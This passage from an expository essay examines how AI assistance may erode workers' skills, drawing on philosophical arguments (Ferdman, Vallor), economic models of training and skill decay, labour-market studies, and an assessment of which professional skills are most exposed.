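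A better reply for workplaces doesn't depend on a theory of the good life. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI system that performs every task flawlessly once someone has set the goal. People would still have to decide which goals to pursue, and someone would have to answer for the results. They would therefore need to be able to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or revise a way of working, and take part in shared practices. Yao calls it "capacity dissolution" when the output continues but people can no longer explain, challenge or repair the work behind it. A manager who approves a market analysis without knowing its assumptions is in this position, even if the manager is happy.

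This reply protects less than Ferdman wants. Yao requires only that enough people at different levels can explain and contest decisions, not that everyone understands everything. That requirement is a reason for a firm to change the Leeds office, but not for anyone to stop using an assistant to plan a holiday.

Psychology may offer another approach. Imagining the Digital Future's *Organizations cannot be resilient if they don't focus their policies and practices* starts from self-determination theory, in which well-being depends on competence, autonomy and relatedness. It warns that AI can undermine these needs while seeming to meet them, as when people think they can write but depend on the tool. Researchers can study these needs without first agreeing on what makes a life good.

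### Measuring hostility

Ferdman gives no scale for her axes and no way to weigh one against another. A mathematician working alone in a quiet room would score low on bodily involvement and interaction but may still be thinking hard. A busy office could score high on both even if its staff have no time to think.

Researchers also risk circular reasoning. If they call an environment hostile because the people in it have lost capacities, they cannot then use its hostility to explain the loss.

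Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring the work environment before they measure people's skills. In the two offices, they could count how many problems each junior frames in a week and how long colleagues spend discussing drafts. Yao also suggests asking whether people can refuse a way of working without a hidden penalty. In Leeds they cannot, because rejected reports do not count towards the quota. A year later, the researchers could give juniors in both offices new problems to solve without AI.

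Even then, a difference between Bristol and Leeds would not show which axis mattered, because the offices differ on all three. The firm could instead keep the quota in Leeds and randomly assign half the juniors to a weekly discussion. That would test the effect of interaction, but only on forecasting. To show that a capacity had changed, the firm would need to test the juniors on several unrelated kinds of problem.

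ANU's *TWCF Project Description*, on machines that take over moral decisions, argues that society cannot wait for long-term studies of human moral skill. It proposes to examine the deskilling argument philosophically and test its empirical claims in psychology experiments. This is a sensible way to find weak premises early, but short experiments would miss a loss of skill that builds up over years.

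### What happens to the time saved

Ferdman concedes that an AI assistant is not capacity-hostile if handing it a task frees people to develop other capacities. Her conclusion therefore depends partly on what people do with the time they save.

Many workers may not get any spare time from AI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites recent research suggesting that language models can make work more intense, including for teachers, who often spend extra time checking what the models produce. Yu and colleagues found that AI made short tasks feel easier without making them faster overall. When AI does save time, an employer can raise the quota to fill it, as the Leeds office did.

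People may also gain abilities that older tests do not measure. One recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* thought that people who grow up with AI might have "an entirely new book of skills". *AI as Part of Self* (2026) treats outside aids to thinking as part of human intelligence, which would make testing people without their tools a bit like testing them without pen and paper.

This objection is strongest when people still judge the results. *AI as Part of Self* itself attributes the danger to "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over evaluation and people develop no new role. That describes Leeds better than Bristol, so a manager would probably make similar decisions under either view.

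### Whether desk work needs bodies

Ferdman draws mostly on moral life and friendship to argue for bodily involvement. She argues that people recognise one another as moral beings partly through voice and gaze, and that this takes more effort through a screen. It is less clear why an analyst would need to be with other people in person to learn forecasting. The customer-support agents who kept some of their gains during outages had learned at least partly from written suggestions.

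Her position is not entirely consistent. She calls practice in person a necessary part of building a capacity, but elsewhere says that people might come to share the value of a skill online, though with much more difficulty. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend. A senior analyst at the same table can see a junior hesitate and ask why, and juniors can overhear how others deal with problems.

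If the firm opened a third office where juniors framed problems and discussed drafts by video, they would probably keep most of what the Bristol juniors have. For desk work, then, interaction seems to matter more than physical presence. AI may be reducing interaction too. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 43% of leaders cited fewer constructive debates as an effect of AI use, and 34% cited less collaboration. These are opinions, so they are weak evidence that debate or collaboration has declined.

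### Vallor on moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor had already made a related argument about moral skills, the skills people need to act well. *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) considers soldiers who supervise automated weapons. Soldiers learn to judge when force is justified through repeated practice and feedback from more experienced people. Approving or vetoing a machine's decisions takes a much narrower set of skills. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, or may be watching dozens of drones at once. Overruling the machine well also requires expertise that comes from making similar decisions, which the soldiers no longer make.

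Vallor thinks the loss of soldiers' moral skill would be serious even if machines made these decisions better than soldiers do. Many people would be sorry if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand, even if machines made plenty of them, and Vallor thinks moral skill matters far more than craft. The loss would also matter in practice, because ideals such as honour and compassion restrain soldiers in war and help societies make peace afterwards.

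Ferdman extends this reasoning from moral skill to thinking, creativity and the will. That makes her argument relevant to far more kinds of work, but it also gives her more to prove. The harm in someone letting an assistant plan their week is less clear than an army's need for people who can tell when not to shoot.

Vallor writes that whether a technology deskills people is "an empirical question" and depends on how they use it. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying so they could do more demanding work. In the 1920s, some people feared that the telephone would ruin ordinary social life.

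Vallor's paper mostly proposes remedies for institutions. Armies could automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, and leave soldiers plenty of practice at the rest. They could also use AI to point out morally important features of a battlefield or to give soldiers feedback on their decisions. Vallor doubts that simulators can replace real decisions, because so little is at stake in a simulation. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (Vallor, 2017) is stricter, calling support for people's moral and intellectual growth the "only acceptable use" of AI. Taken literally, that would rule out some of the harmless automation that Ferdman accepts.

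### Who should prevent the loss

Some writers put more of the responsibility on individuals. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds no sure way to stop people from always handing the same kind of task to AI, but suggests that self-reflection may help them notice what they are losing. According to *What we lose when we stop practising*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, Kevin Crowston, co-author of the review of deskilling studies, also recommends starting with awareness. People who know about deskilling can choose which skills to keep.

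This advice assumes that people can tell when they depend too much on a tool. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* claims that individuals can feel their own decline and stop, while institutions face pressure to continue. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less, which gives reason to doubt the claim about individuals. An analyst who did notice would still have to meet the quota.

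*Rituals and Machines* (2019) warns that the skill model of virtue, on which Vallor relies, can lead to blaming individuals too much, because it assumes that people can freely and rationally choose how to use technology. It also criticises treating the problem mainly as one of design, since designers cannot reshape social practices as they please. That criticism applies to some of Ferdman's proposals, such as assistants that limit usage time and encourage users to talk to other people instead. A company that sells assistants may not want to build one that people learn to do without, and users of such an assistant could switch to a different one.

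*Rituals and Machines* draws instead on Confucian *li*, the shared rituals and courtesies through which a community teaches its members how to behave. The Tuesday meeting in Bristol works a little like this. A junior does not need unusual willpower to prepare a defence of a draft, because everyone else in the room has prepared one too.

Individual choices still matter. Developers learning Trio with the same assistant used it in very different ways and got very different quiz scores. Prior ability may explain part of that difference, but a purely structural account would leave it out.

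Workers who lose practice often don't decide how their work is organised. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which maps the risks of AI agents at work, concludes that when agents assist workers instead of replacing them, the risks fall on the individual worker rather than the organisation. In Leeds, the juniors would miss the chance to learn forecasting, but only a manager could lower the quota.

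## Why employers may let skills run down

The manager in Leeds could lower the quota, but may have good business reasons not to. A junior analyst who works out a forecast by hand takes longer than the AI tool and makes more mistakes, so the firm loses output now in exchange for a better analyst next year. By then the analyst may work for a competitor, or the tool may have improved so much that the firm seldom needs the skill.

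In 2026, economists published several models that can show why a well-informed employer might let workers' skills decline, and under what conditions. Most of the numbers in these models are illustrative, so the models can't show how many employers face those conditions.

### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

In 1962, the economist Gary Becker explained part of the problem in his work on general training, which teaches skills that many employers can use. Suppose the investment firm spends £10,000 training an analyst, which raises the value of the analyst's work from £60,000 to £75,000 a year. In a competitive market, any rival would pay the analyst up to £75,000, so the firm must either match that or lose the analyst, and in both cases it never recovers the £10,000.

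Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, and earn more later. Firms share the cost of training only for skills that are useless elsewhere, such as knowing how to use the firm's own database.

By this logic, an analyst who wants to learn forecasting could accept a lower salary in exchange for fewer reports. But many firms have fixed pay bands, and a new graduate with rent to pay can't give up much salary. Real labour markets, however, are less competitive than Becker assumed. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the 1990s that firms can profit from general training if wages rise by less than workers' output. If rivals offered the trained analyst only £68,000, the firm could match that, keep £7,000 a year and recover its costs in under 18 months.

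A firm that uses AI can invest in a worker's skill without a training course, by giving the worker tasks that the AI would do better.

### How much practice keeps a skill steady

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model this investment over two periods. The model has four main quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- **AI capability (α):** the share of a standard workload that the AI completes correctly when it works.
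- **Failure probability (π):** how often the AI fails or meets a case it can't handle alone.
- **Worker skill (s):** the share of the same workload that the worker could complete correctly without AI.
- **Engagement (h):** the share of the work that the firm routes through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI.

The model covers workers less capable than the AI (s < α). Engaging them lowers output whenever the AI is working. When the AI fails, they do the task alone, and the firm depends on their fallback skill.

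A worker's skill changes in two ways during each period:

- Loss = γ(1 − h)(1 − π)(α − s)
- Gain = φhπ(1 − π)(α − s)

Here γ is the rate of forgetting and φ is the rate of learning. Workers forget when the AI works and the firm leaves them out. They learn when the firm involves them and the AI works only some of the time. Both effects are larger for workers who are further behind the AI.

In an invented example, the AI completes 90% of the work correctly and fails 10% of the time, an analyst completes 60% correctly, γ is 0.2 and φ is 1. If the firm leaves everything to the AI, the analyst's skill falls by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.054, from 0.6 to 0.546. If the firm involves the analyst fully, skill rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, from 0.6 to 0.627.

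Skill stays the same when the loss equals the gain. The terms (1 − π) and (α − s) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves γ(1 − h) = φhπ, or

h = γ / (γ + φπ).

In the example, this is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so the firm has to route two-thirds of the work through the analyst to prevent a decline. If the AI failed only 1% of the time, the figure would rise to 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. The firm would then need the analyst's fallback skill a tenth as often, but would have to give up almost all the benefit of automation to preserve it. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial control rooms.

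#### What the practice costs

In the model, a firm might refuse because involving the worker can lower output. When the AI works, output is α + δh(s − α), where δ measures how strongly the worker's involvement moves output towards the worker's own level. If δ is 0.5, involving the analyst in two-thirds of the work lowers output while the AI is working from 0.9 to 0.8. Average output, including the 10% of the time when the analyst works alone, falls from 0.87 to 0.78.

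The firm has therefore given up 0.09 of output to prevent a skill loss of 0.054. In the next period it needs that skill only when the AI fails, so the benefit is about 0.005. The firm would also have to pay a more skilled analyst a higher wage. Even if δ were only 0.05, the practice would reduce output by 0.009, still more than one period's benefit. If the benefit lasted two periods, however, it could then make up for the lost output.

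This calculation counts a failed task as ordinary lost revenue, so it would understate the value of workers' ability to take over when the AI fails in a hospital, where one failure can do far more harm than a late report. An investment firm's AI might also fail on exactly the funds where a mistake costs the most.

#### What the model assumes about learning

The claim that a more reliable AI requires more engagement depends on how people learn. In the main version of the model, workers learn nothing from an AI that never fails, even if they take part in every task. The support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues seem to have learned from suggestions that worked, so that assumption is probably too strong.

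Singh and colleagues consider other versions, including one in which workers learn only while the AI is working. If the learning rate is set to give the same result when the AI fails 10% of the time, the engagement needed to keep the analyst's skill steady stays at 0.67 however reliable the AI becomes. Choosing between these versions would require data on how much workers learn from successes and from failures.

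Another questionable assumption is that the loss grows with the gap between worker and AI. If the AI's capability rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the uninvolved analyst would lose 0.063 instead of 0.054, but it isn't obvious why someone should forget faster because the software got better. Workers who match or outperform the AI lose nothing in the model, so it can't describe an expert who is better than the AI but becomes rusty.

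### Which workers get the practice

The model predicts that if workers cannot change employers, the firm will give the most practice to its least skilled workers. The firm wants people who are just good enough to take over when the AI fails. Less skilled workers improve more with each hour of practice because they are further behind, and extra skill raises their wages less than it raises those of more skilled workers. Workers who are already good enough get no practice, and their skills decline.

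The prediction can reverse when workers can move between firms. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm and assume that both pay the same market wage for a given level of skill. Workers then choose a job partly for what it will teach them, so firms can recruit by offering practice. A firm loses the least output when it offers practice to people who are almost as good as the AI. Involving an analyst with a skill of 0.85 loses only a sixth as much output as involving one with a skill of 0.6, because the first analyst is 0.05 below the AI and the second is 0.3 below. Extra skill is also worth more to the better analyst, because wages in the model rise faster at higher skill levels.

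A firm might let its strongest analysts build forecasts themselves while its juniors approve AI drafts. This may help the firm keep good staff, but the juniors, who most need practice, get the least.

The reversal depends on workers caring enough about what they will learn. If they choose jobs mainly for other reasons, such as a short commute, the chance to practice does little to attract them, but they can still take their skills to a rival. The model then gives Becker's result, in which firms usually invest less in skill than they would if workers couldn't leave, and never more.

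A firm can also profit from training that another firm provides. In a numerical example, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and the other not at all. Workers later choose employers again, so the second firm benefits from skills the first one built. It earns 7.732 per worker, while the firm that did the training earns 7.465. But the AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is weak evidence about firms with a reliable tool.

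### The augmentation trap

Singh and colleagues' firm cares about its own profit. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask when such choices leave the worker worse off than if AI had never arrived. In their model, someone chooses the share of work done with AI, u, and a worker with skill S then produces

(1 − u)S + (A + BS − Cu)u.

The first part is the worker's own output. In the second part, A is what the tool adds regardless of who uses it, B is how much the tool's value depends on the user's skill, and C reduces the benefit of heavier use, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill moves towards the worker's full potential multiplied by (1 − u), where u is the share of work done with AI. If an analyst always uses AI for half the work, their skill eventually falls to half of its potential.

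The table applies these formulas to a worker who would produce 100 a year without AI. A, B and C are all 1, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year. The worker discounts future output by 10% a year and the manager by 33%. Caosun and Aral use these rates for a worker with a ten-year career and a manager who expects to stay three years.

| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 13% | 26% |
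| Output at first | 111 | 119 |
| Output after three years | 104 | 104 |
| Output in the long run | 98 | 93 |
| Skill in the long run | 88 | 74 |

Even the worker chooses an amount of AI that eventually lowers output below its starting level of 100. The choice is rational because the gains come first, and output takes about seven years to fall below that level. Over the whole period, at a 10% discount rate, the worker's output is worth about 1.6% more than it would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral call the eventual shortfall a steady-state loss.

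The manager chooses twice as much AI. Output now falls below 100 after about four and a half years, by which time the manager may well have left. At the worker's discount rate, the result is worth about 0.3% less than never having AI. This is the augmentation trap, in which someone else's choice leaves the worker worse off overall than having no AI. The harm is tiny here but could be larger with other numbers. The calculation assumes that the worker benefits from everything they produce, but a worker on a fixed salary would get less from the early gains.

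A patient employer can also lead workers into the trap if it ignores what their skill is worth outside the firm. A software engineer in a city with many employers can threaten to leave if the firm takes away all coding practice, because that skill can get them another job. An engineer in a town with one large employer has less power to object.

In the model, the trap can't occur if workers decide for themselves whether to use AI and their interests match the firm's, because they could always choose not to use it. But real workers who need a promotion this year may be as short-sighted as their managers.

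Caosun and Aral conclude that warning people about deskilling won't be enough to stop it, since even a fully informed decision-maker may accept the loss of skill. In a BCG survey cited by Singh and colleagues, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Their answers are only impressions, but they suggest that ignorance doesn't fully explain why employers let skills run down.

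#### When small differences grow

The outcome can be worse for novices if the tool helps weaker workers most. Novices then use it more, learn less and come to need it more, while skilled workers use it little and keep improving. In one illustration, workers whose starting skill is just below a threshold of about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, while those who start just above it reach their full potential of 5. A slightly more impatient manager raises the threshold, so the same junior could end up on either side of it depending on who is in charge.

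Nobody falls to zero skill at a job they do every day. The model produces that result because it assumes that AI use always displaces learning, which Caosun and Aral acknowledge as a limitation. They give customer-service scripting as an example of work where full automation leaves workers worse off, yet agents at the support centre kept some of their gains when the AI was down. Their example of work where people keep using their skills but still lose in the long run is entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting. Both examples illustrate the model and are not based on measurements of those jobs.

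In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) reach a similar result with a different model, in which people put in less effort when AI helps more. Since effort builds skill, better assistance can lower productivity in the long run. The result therefore doesn't depend on Caosun and Aral's formula. But both models assume that people learn mainly by doing the work themselves, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

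### Testing the employer models

Caosun and Aral suggest using AI outages to test whether heavy users get worse at working alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already made a similar comparison at the support centre and found the opposite. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests a loss of skill, subject to the doubts already described. Neither study tests why an employer chose a given amount of AI, which is the main subject of these models.

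Caosun and Aral's model predicts that experienced workers will use AI more for tasks that need judgement, and novices more for routine ones. They cite research by Sarkar on coding tools that gives this some support. Experienced developers accepted more suggestions from AI agents, while less experienced developers accepted more from autocomplete. But developers could behave this way even if neither tool affected their skills.

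The most direct test would be to change managers' incentives. Caosun and Aral propose randomly giving some managers short-term bonuses and others bonuses based on several years' performance. If the model is right, managers with short-term bonuses should use AI more heavily and their staff should lose more skill, at least in jobs near the trap. Caosun and Aral report no results from such a test.

Singh and colleagues' reversal is also untested. To test it, researchers would need data on which tasks each worker does with AI and which workers change employers. Showing that a firm gives its best analysts the most interesting work would be weak evidence, because firms did that long before AI.

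### Who trains the next experts

A firm that lets its analysts' skills decline can hire from elsewhere, as long as other firms are still training people. Caosun and Aral note that if many firms neglect the same skill, the whole economy can run short of experts, and no single firm has much reason to prevent it.

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies how this could happen with tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly gain through practice. In the model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. Novices do routine work beside an expert and later become as skilled as that expert. The best experts therefore spread their methods by taking on several novices each.

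Becker's solution was for trainees to pay for their own training, but trainees in Ide's model have only their labour to offer. They have no savings, and no bank will lend against know-how it can't check or repossess. A novice might be willing to work unpaid to learn from the best expert, but has no money to pay the expert as well. Ide points to junior bankers, who work very long hours partly for the chance to learn from experts.

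Automation makes novices' labour less valuable, so the best experts take on fewer of them. In Ide's numerical illustration, each active expert has 1.7 novices on average, and automation cuts this to 1.2. Output immediately rises by about 68%, partly because the machines do the routine work better and partly because the displaced novices go to less skilled experts, who can now run projects of their own. But those novices learn less. Growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period, with each period lasting about ten years, judging by the model's discount rate. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new automation.

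Every novice in this illustration still has a job, so entry-level employment figures could look good while training gets worse. At the investment firm, the best analyst might go from training three juniors to training one. The other two might find work at a smaller firm and never see how that analyst handles an unusual fund.

Automation may also lead the best experts to need more novices in total, if it saves them enough time to run more projects. New kinds of junior work would also raise demand for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but acknowledges that nobody has direct evidence on where the displaced juniors go. Reports that graduates are joining smaller firms are anecdotal.

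The premise that juniors learn from nearby experts has better support. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. The study was about office closures, not AI.

#### When the routine work disappears

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Missing Junior Loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the number of people who can later check what AI produces. The shortage would appear just as firms had more AI output to check. Senior staff may worsen the shortage by recording their knowledge to train the systems, which makes it easier for a firm to do without successors.

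Like Bainbridge's argument about operators, this one holds only where routine work is good practice for expert work.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on tasks the AI doesn't cover, and fewer of those tasks remain each year. In the main simulation, the firm has too few seniors from 2032, and the lost output grows from 1.5% in 2035 to 9% in 2050. These dates are not reliable forecasts, because Catrinescu assumed the pace of AI adoption and had no measured rate for how quickly AI picks up experts' tacit knowledge.

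The simulation suggests why a firm might wait too long to act. The firm saves money on junior staff immediately, while the shortage of seniors costs it nothing for several years. Once the shortage starts to cost money, the firm can't fix it quickly, because it can't train a senior analyst in a month.

#### What the job figures show

Catrinescu also cites figures showing that, in the American occupations most exposed to generative AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

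This is consistent with AI replacing some junior work, but it could have other causes. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy, and the OECD found that language models seemed to play a limited part in young people's difficulties. Ide cites other studies with mixed results, including one from Denmark that found chatbots had little effect on earnings.

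Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the figures would not yet show a shortage of experts. Some of the missing juniors may learn elsewhere, and firms may need fewer experts in future. Researchers could learn more by following individual graduates to see who trains them and how well they work alone ten years later.

### Knowledge that nobody is paid to maintain

People also learn from strangers. A programmer who solves a rare fault and explains the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, helps thousands of others but gains little. If the programmer gets the answer from an AI tool instead, they may never write that explanation.

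Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect of learning in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. Their model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. People who study a case for themselves learn about it and also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but they consider only the first benefit when deciding how hard to study.

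If an AI agent gives each person good advice about their own case, people sensibly study less, and their decisions improve at first. But they also add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. Later generations inherit less general knowledge and have less reason to study, because facts about a particular case are hard to use without it. At the extreme, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, general knowledge disappears and even accurate advice about individual cases becomes useless.

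General knowledge can collapse completely only if people's effort is extremely sensitive to rewards. In the model, the cost of effort rises as a power of effort, and collapse is possible only if the exponent is below 1.25. When little general knowledge is left, this means roughly that a 1% fall in the reward for studying would cut studying by more than 4%. If people are less sensitive than this, general knowledge can shrink but won't disappear. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this sensitivity.

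The critique also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. This objection is strong, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's part in designing new proteins, but they relax the assumption in an extension. There, if AI adds some general knowledge but can't fully replace what people contribute, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people cannot pass on what they know. Ide's model includes overlapping generations, and knowledge still spreads more slowly when fewer novices work with the best experts.

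These doubts matter because the proposed remedy is drastic. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. It would also do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be small, since people would permanently get worse advice. The model also supports a much milder policy of making it easier for people to share what they learn, which raises welfare in the model however accurate the AI is.

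The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow. According to figures collected by Catrinescu, new questions on the site fell from more than 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models but accelerated after ChatGPT appeared. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

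These figures support the prediction that people share less when AI can answer their questions, but they don't show that programmers collectively know less. Many of the missing questions may have been repeats, and programmers may now share solutions elsewhere, including in the code they publish.

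## Which professional and academic skills are most exposed

Programmers took up AI early and are easy to study, so much of the evidence on deskilling concerns code. Other skills are more exposed the more of these four tests they meet:

1. AI can execute the task.
2. People learn the skill mainly by doing that task.
3. Their later judgement depends on the skill.
4. The loss stays hidden while the tool works.

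Spelling meets only some of the criteria for a highly exposed skill. Software can correct it, and people who never correct their own mistakes may get worse at it. But an editor who spells badly can still see that an argument is weak, so the loss does little harm.

The table applies the tests to ten skills. An entry is "measured" if a test of people or AI systems supports it, "reported" if people in the field say so, and "inferred" if its only basis is how the work is done.

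| Skill | AI can do the task | People learn it by doing it | Later judgement depends on it | Loss stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging and understanding code | Yes (measured) | Yes (measured) | Yes (reported) | Partly (inferred) |
| Clinical reasoning | Partly (measured) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (inferred) |
| Physical examination | No (inferred) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Partly (inferred) |
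| Legal research and drafting | Partly (reported) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |
| Freelance writing and translation | Mostly (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (inferred) |
| Academic writing | Mostly (reported) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Literature review | Partly (reported) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
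| Data analysis | Mostly (measured) | Yes (measured) | Partly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Mathematical proof | Yes (measured) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) | Yes (reported) |
| Peer review | Partly (reported) | Partly (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |

Mathematical proof and debugging look the most exposed. A row of yeses means that a skill could easily decline, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost it. The last column contains no measurements. To supply them, researchers would have to find workers whose unassisted performance had fallen and check whether their managers had noticed.

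### What employers ask for and pay for

Labour-market studies look at whole jobs, and they show what employers want from workers, not what workers can do alone. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) compares what American jobs required in 2011 and 2025, using O*NET, a database that draws on surveys of workers. O*NET rates how important various abilities, skills and kinds of knowledge are to each job, and what level of each the job requires. The paper combines the two ratings into a score for required proficiency.

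One study estimated exposure to AI by matching descriptions of 383 AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to those in the O*NET occupational database and tracking how well models scored. A second measure used research and news about AI. Deductive reasoning was the most exposed capability on the benchmark measure, and mathematicians were the most exposed occupation on both measures.

Within a job, required proficiency tended to rise for the capabilities more exposed to AI. On an exposure scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.25 was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point. Between jobs, the same difference was associated with a fall of 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points in the combined requirements. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that exposed jobs now require more proficiency in a narrower range of capabilities.

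Both results can be true because the comparison within jobs is relative. If a job's score for reasoning falls from 60 to 59 while its score for mechanical knowledge falls from 40 to 35, reasoning has risen relative to mechanical knowledge even though the job requires less of both. Required levels fell widely between 2011 and 2025, so some skills described as needing "higher" proficiency may only have fallen less than others.

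The narrowing is uncertain too. A job's combined score can fall because the job needs slightly less of everything, without any change in its range. When the researchers analysed abilities, knowledge and skills separately, only the fall in abilities was statistically clear. When they left each capability's importance to the job out of the scoring, the gain within jobs more than halved on the benchmark measure and was indistinguishable from zero on the other. The benchmark scores start in 2023, so generative AI can't explain the changes over most of the period.

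Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), however, found in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* that companies in China with more AI patents asked for a wider range of skills, including some that were not yet standard for the occupation. They analysed 14 million job advertisements that publicly listed companies placed between 2018 and 2022. The companies with more AI patents also described their jobs more clearly, so their longer lists of skills may partly reflect better advertisements rather than broader jobs. Nearly all the advertisements appeared before ChatGPT was released.

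#### Schooling and experience

In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) studied American earnings from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the most exposed occupations, the extra pay associated with each year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points, from about 7.5 (at this size, a log point is close to one per cent). On those figures, four more years of education would go with about 32% higher pay instead of 35%.

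The extra pay for another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers about three years into their careers, did not clearly change for those at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points for those at 25.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by distinguishing tacit knowledge, such as sensing which client needs a closer look, from codified knowledge, such as tax rules, which people can write down and AI can supply. In their model, the AI's codified knowledge adds to the worker's. If a worker has 10 units and the AI has none, learning one more unit raises the total by 10%. If the AI also has 10, learning one more raises the total by only 5%, so the schooling that teaches that unit is worth less.

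In the model, tacit knowledge becomes more valuable if workers need it to use this extra information. The gain is largest early in a career, when people learn fastest from practice. Later, the gain can be smaller than what workers lose when AI makes the tools and routines they know obsolete.

The result fits the worry that useful practice is becoming scarce, since employers seem to pay more for early experience just as AI takes over some of the work that provides it. But pay could also rise faster early in a career without any change in skill, if firms hired fewer beginners and kept only the best. The study measures experience as years since people left school and doesn't record what they practised in those years.

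#### What is left when AI's tasks are gone

In an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) estimated how jobs would change if they lost the tasks that people already bring to Claude. It used conversations from November 2025 and a model that predicts from a task's description how many years of schooling it requires. The tasks in the Claude data required an average of 14.4 years, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy, so the average job would require less schooling without them.

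Some jobs would change much more than others. Travel agents would no longer plan tours but would still print tickets and collect payments. Technical writers would no longer analyse developments in their field but would still draw sketches. Real estate managers, in contrast, would keep the more skilled work of negotiating, while AI took over their sales records.

This estimate of job deskilling assumes that people stop doing a task once AI can help with it, but a travel agent may instead use Claude to plan more tours. Years of schooling are also a rough guide to skill. Anthropic acknowledges that its method rates an electrician's task of connecting wires to circuit breakers as requiring little education, though the work takes a lot of expertise.

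### Debugging and understanding code

Debugging software was the most common task in Anthropic's data, making up 6% of conversations with its chatbot and about a tenth of the requests that business customers sent from their own programs. In Shen and Tamkin's study, debugging was also the skill in which developers who had learned a library with AI fell furthest behind those who had learned it without AI.

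A programmer using an AI tool can fix an error without understanding it. For example, if a payroll program pays an employee twice, the tool might find two identical records and add a line that deletes duplicates. The next payslip would be correct. But a programmer who traced the fault by hand might have discovered that some employees have two part-time contracts with the same pay, and that the new line would soon cost one of them half a month's wages. Until then, neither the programmer nor the manager would have any sign that something was wrong. Many other faults crash the program at once, so the loss of debugging skill is only partly hidden.

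*From Producing to Validating* argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can require more seniority than writing the code. It also cites research on coding agents in which the AI took over much of the implementation, setup and debugging, while people increasingly reviewed the results. A junior developer who joins such a team starts by reviewing code, which can require more experience than writing it.

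### Clinical reasoning

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, reviewed 22 papers and found 17 concerns about AI and doctors' skills. They matched 12 of these to the skills in a British examination for trainee physicians. The concerns included poorer reasoning and judgement (eight papers), weaker clinical knowledge and interpretation (eight), and worse physical examination (six).

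The counts show which skills researchers worry about, but they can't show which have declined, because the papers are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The best measurements in medicine are of polyp detection during colonoscopy, a largely visual skill, and even those conflict.

The review is more useful for explaining how skills might be lost. One of its papers describes pathology departments in which AI handles all the simple tissue samples. Pathologists would lose familiarity with ordinary cases, and the next generation might never become proficient at diagnosing most of the growths they see. In another, an interviewee argued that clinicians gain expertise from the number and difficulty of their cases, not from years in the job. A lighter caseload, one of AI's supposed benefits, may give trainees less practice.

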